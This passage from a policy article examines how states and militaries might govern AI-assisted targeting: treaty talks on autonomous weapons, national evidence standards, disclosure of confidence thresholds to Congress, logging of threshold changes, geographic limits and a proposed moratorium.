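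The report may not bind states to much. At the closing session, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal commentary on the result, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Sari had predicted in August that the idea of context-appropriate judgment would survive undefined, leaving states to fill in the details. He preferred this to a poor definition, which could mislead states.

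At the treaty's Review Conference in November, 128 countries agreed to spend two years on formal talks, but Russia, the United States and Israel led the opposition to making the result binding, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The conference needed consensus, so a few states could block a stronger mandate. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

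A treaty is still possible after this outcome, since the experts will draft an instrument and recommend its legal nature, and Anews reports that a binding protocol is among the options. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The instrument will probably cover only weapons that select and engage targets themselves. A system like Lavender or Maven, which leaves the decision to a person, falls under separate and less advanced UN discussions on military AI.

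### National rules on evidence

In the meantime, national manuals provide the more definite standards. Under Norway's "more likely than not" standard, an analyst with no other evidence can't approve a proposal that has a 40% probability of being a real target, however low someone has set the software's cut-off. The Norwegian manual also requires a planned attack to find "the right person", so a good match to a general profile would not be enough for a strike on a named individual.

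According to Sari, the Danish manual extends verification to any evidence that could help clarify the specific nature of the person or object. A Danish officer who looked only at the score when a recent photograph was available would struggle to meet that standard.

Both rules let the force choose the software setting but limit what a person may do with the result. Unlike a rule about the setting, they still apply after an update or a change of supplier. However, they depend heavily on the person knowing what the score means.

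### Telling Congress

Legislators could require forces to disclose their gate settings. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) want members to question Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The most useful answers about a gate would be the lowest score among the targets a force struck, how often anyone loosened the gate, and who approved each change.

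Witnesses at a September congressional hearing warned that human approval of each strike might not ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

The military case against disclosure is that an enemy could use the information. The threshold alone would help little, but the features behind the score would show the enemy how to disguise a launcher. Officials could give those details in a closed session and publish only totals, which would protect the method but leave outsiders unable to check the totals. Disclosure also comes after the strikes, so its main benefit is to discourage settings that a commander would not want to defend.

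### Logging and approving changes

A force could require approval before anyone loosens a gate. An operator might raise the threshold on their own, but a named commander would have to approve lowering it, and nobody could go below the legal minimum. The force would have to log every change that lets weaker cases through, even if the threshold stays the same. Such changes include a new model version, a shorter review, a different default or a larger request for targets, such as a headquarters asking for 400.

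The Pentagon already has a similar rule for computer code. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and requires developers to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). The rule would probably apply if a coding assistant rewrote the line that holds a weapon's threshold, but it would not apply if a person typed the same new number into a settings page.

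Commanders can reasonably object that a crew facing incoming missiles can't wait for headquarters to loosen a threshold that is too strict. The force could approve emergency settings in advance. For instance, a ship might be allowed to lower its threshold from 95% to 80% during an attack, with the software restoring 95% after 30 minutes. The crew could then act without waiting, and the log would still record when and why the threshold was lowered. The force would have to watch for crews that renewed the emergency setting every half hour.

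### Limits on targets and areas

Limits on where a weapon may operate and what it may attack reduce the harm a bad threshold can do. Sari rejects the ICRC's view of when verification has to happen, but agrees that the ICRC's proposed limits would make an assessment before launch realistic.

Geographic limits are easier to enforce than a probability threshold. An investigator can see from a flight record whether a weapon left its area, but may need thousands of cases to show that its confidence scores were too high. A commander under pressure can also lower the required score more gradually than he can cross a boundary.

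An enemy who learns the limits can exploit them. If a weapon may not search within 500 feet of a school, the enemy will tend to park launchers there, which also endangers the school. The attacker would then need another way to attack the launchers, such as a crewed aircraft with a person checking each target. Directive 3000.09 leaves the limits to the commander, who can adapt them quickly but can also make them so loose that they protect nobody.

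### A moratorium

Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they meet certain conditions. Systems would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and could not use unreliable or unlawfully gathered data. People would need meaningful control, at a speed and volume they can mentally handle. Human Rights Watch mainly argues that testing has not kept up with use, so commanders lack the information to predict what a system will do. It also fears that civilian protection will decline as forces get used to accepting a probability in place of a legal judgment.

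A moratorium would stop the gradual loosening described above, because there would be no automated list to extend. It would also give suppliers and armed forces a strong reason to finish their tests. But the conditions don't include an error rate, so states could disagree for years about whether a system had met them. The limit on mental capacity is easier to test, since a force can measure how many cases an hour its reviewers handle before they start to miss planted errors.

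The military objection to the moratorium is that it would slow the search for mobile launchers by a force that complied, but not by an enemy that ignored it. Some of the launchers that escaped would then fire at towns. Software can also prevent mistakes. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to check, and under the new doctrine AI is expected to compare data from different sensors. Such a check might have caught the outdated record of the school in Minab.

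The proposal's wording may allow such checks, since a tool that only raises objections is arguably not the basis for a targeting decision. States could therefore adopt a narrower moratorium that lets software hold or dismiss a case but not nominate one. This would keep the checks that protect civilians but deny armed forces the main thing they want from the software, which is more targets in less time.
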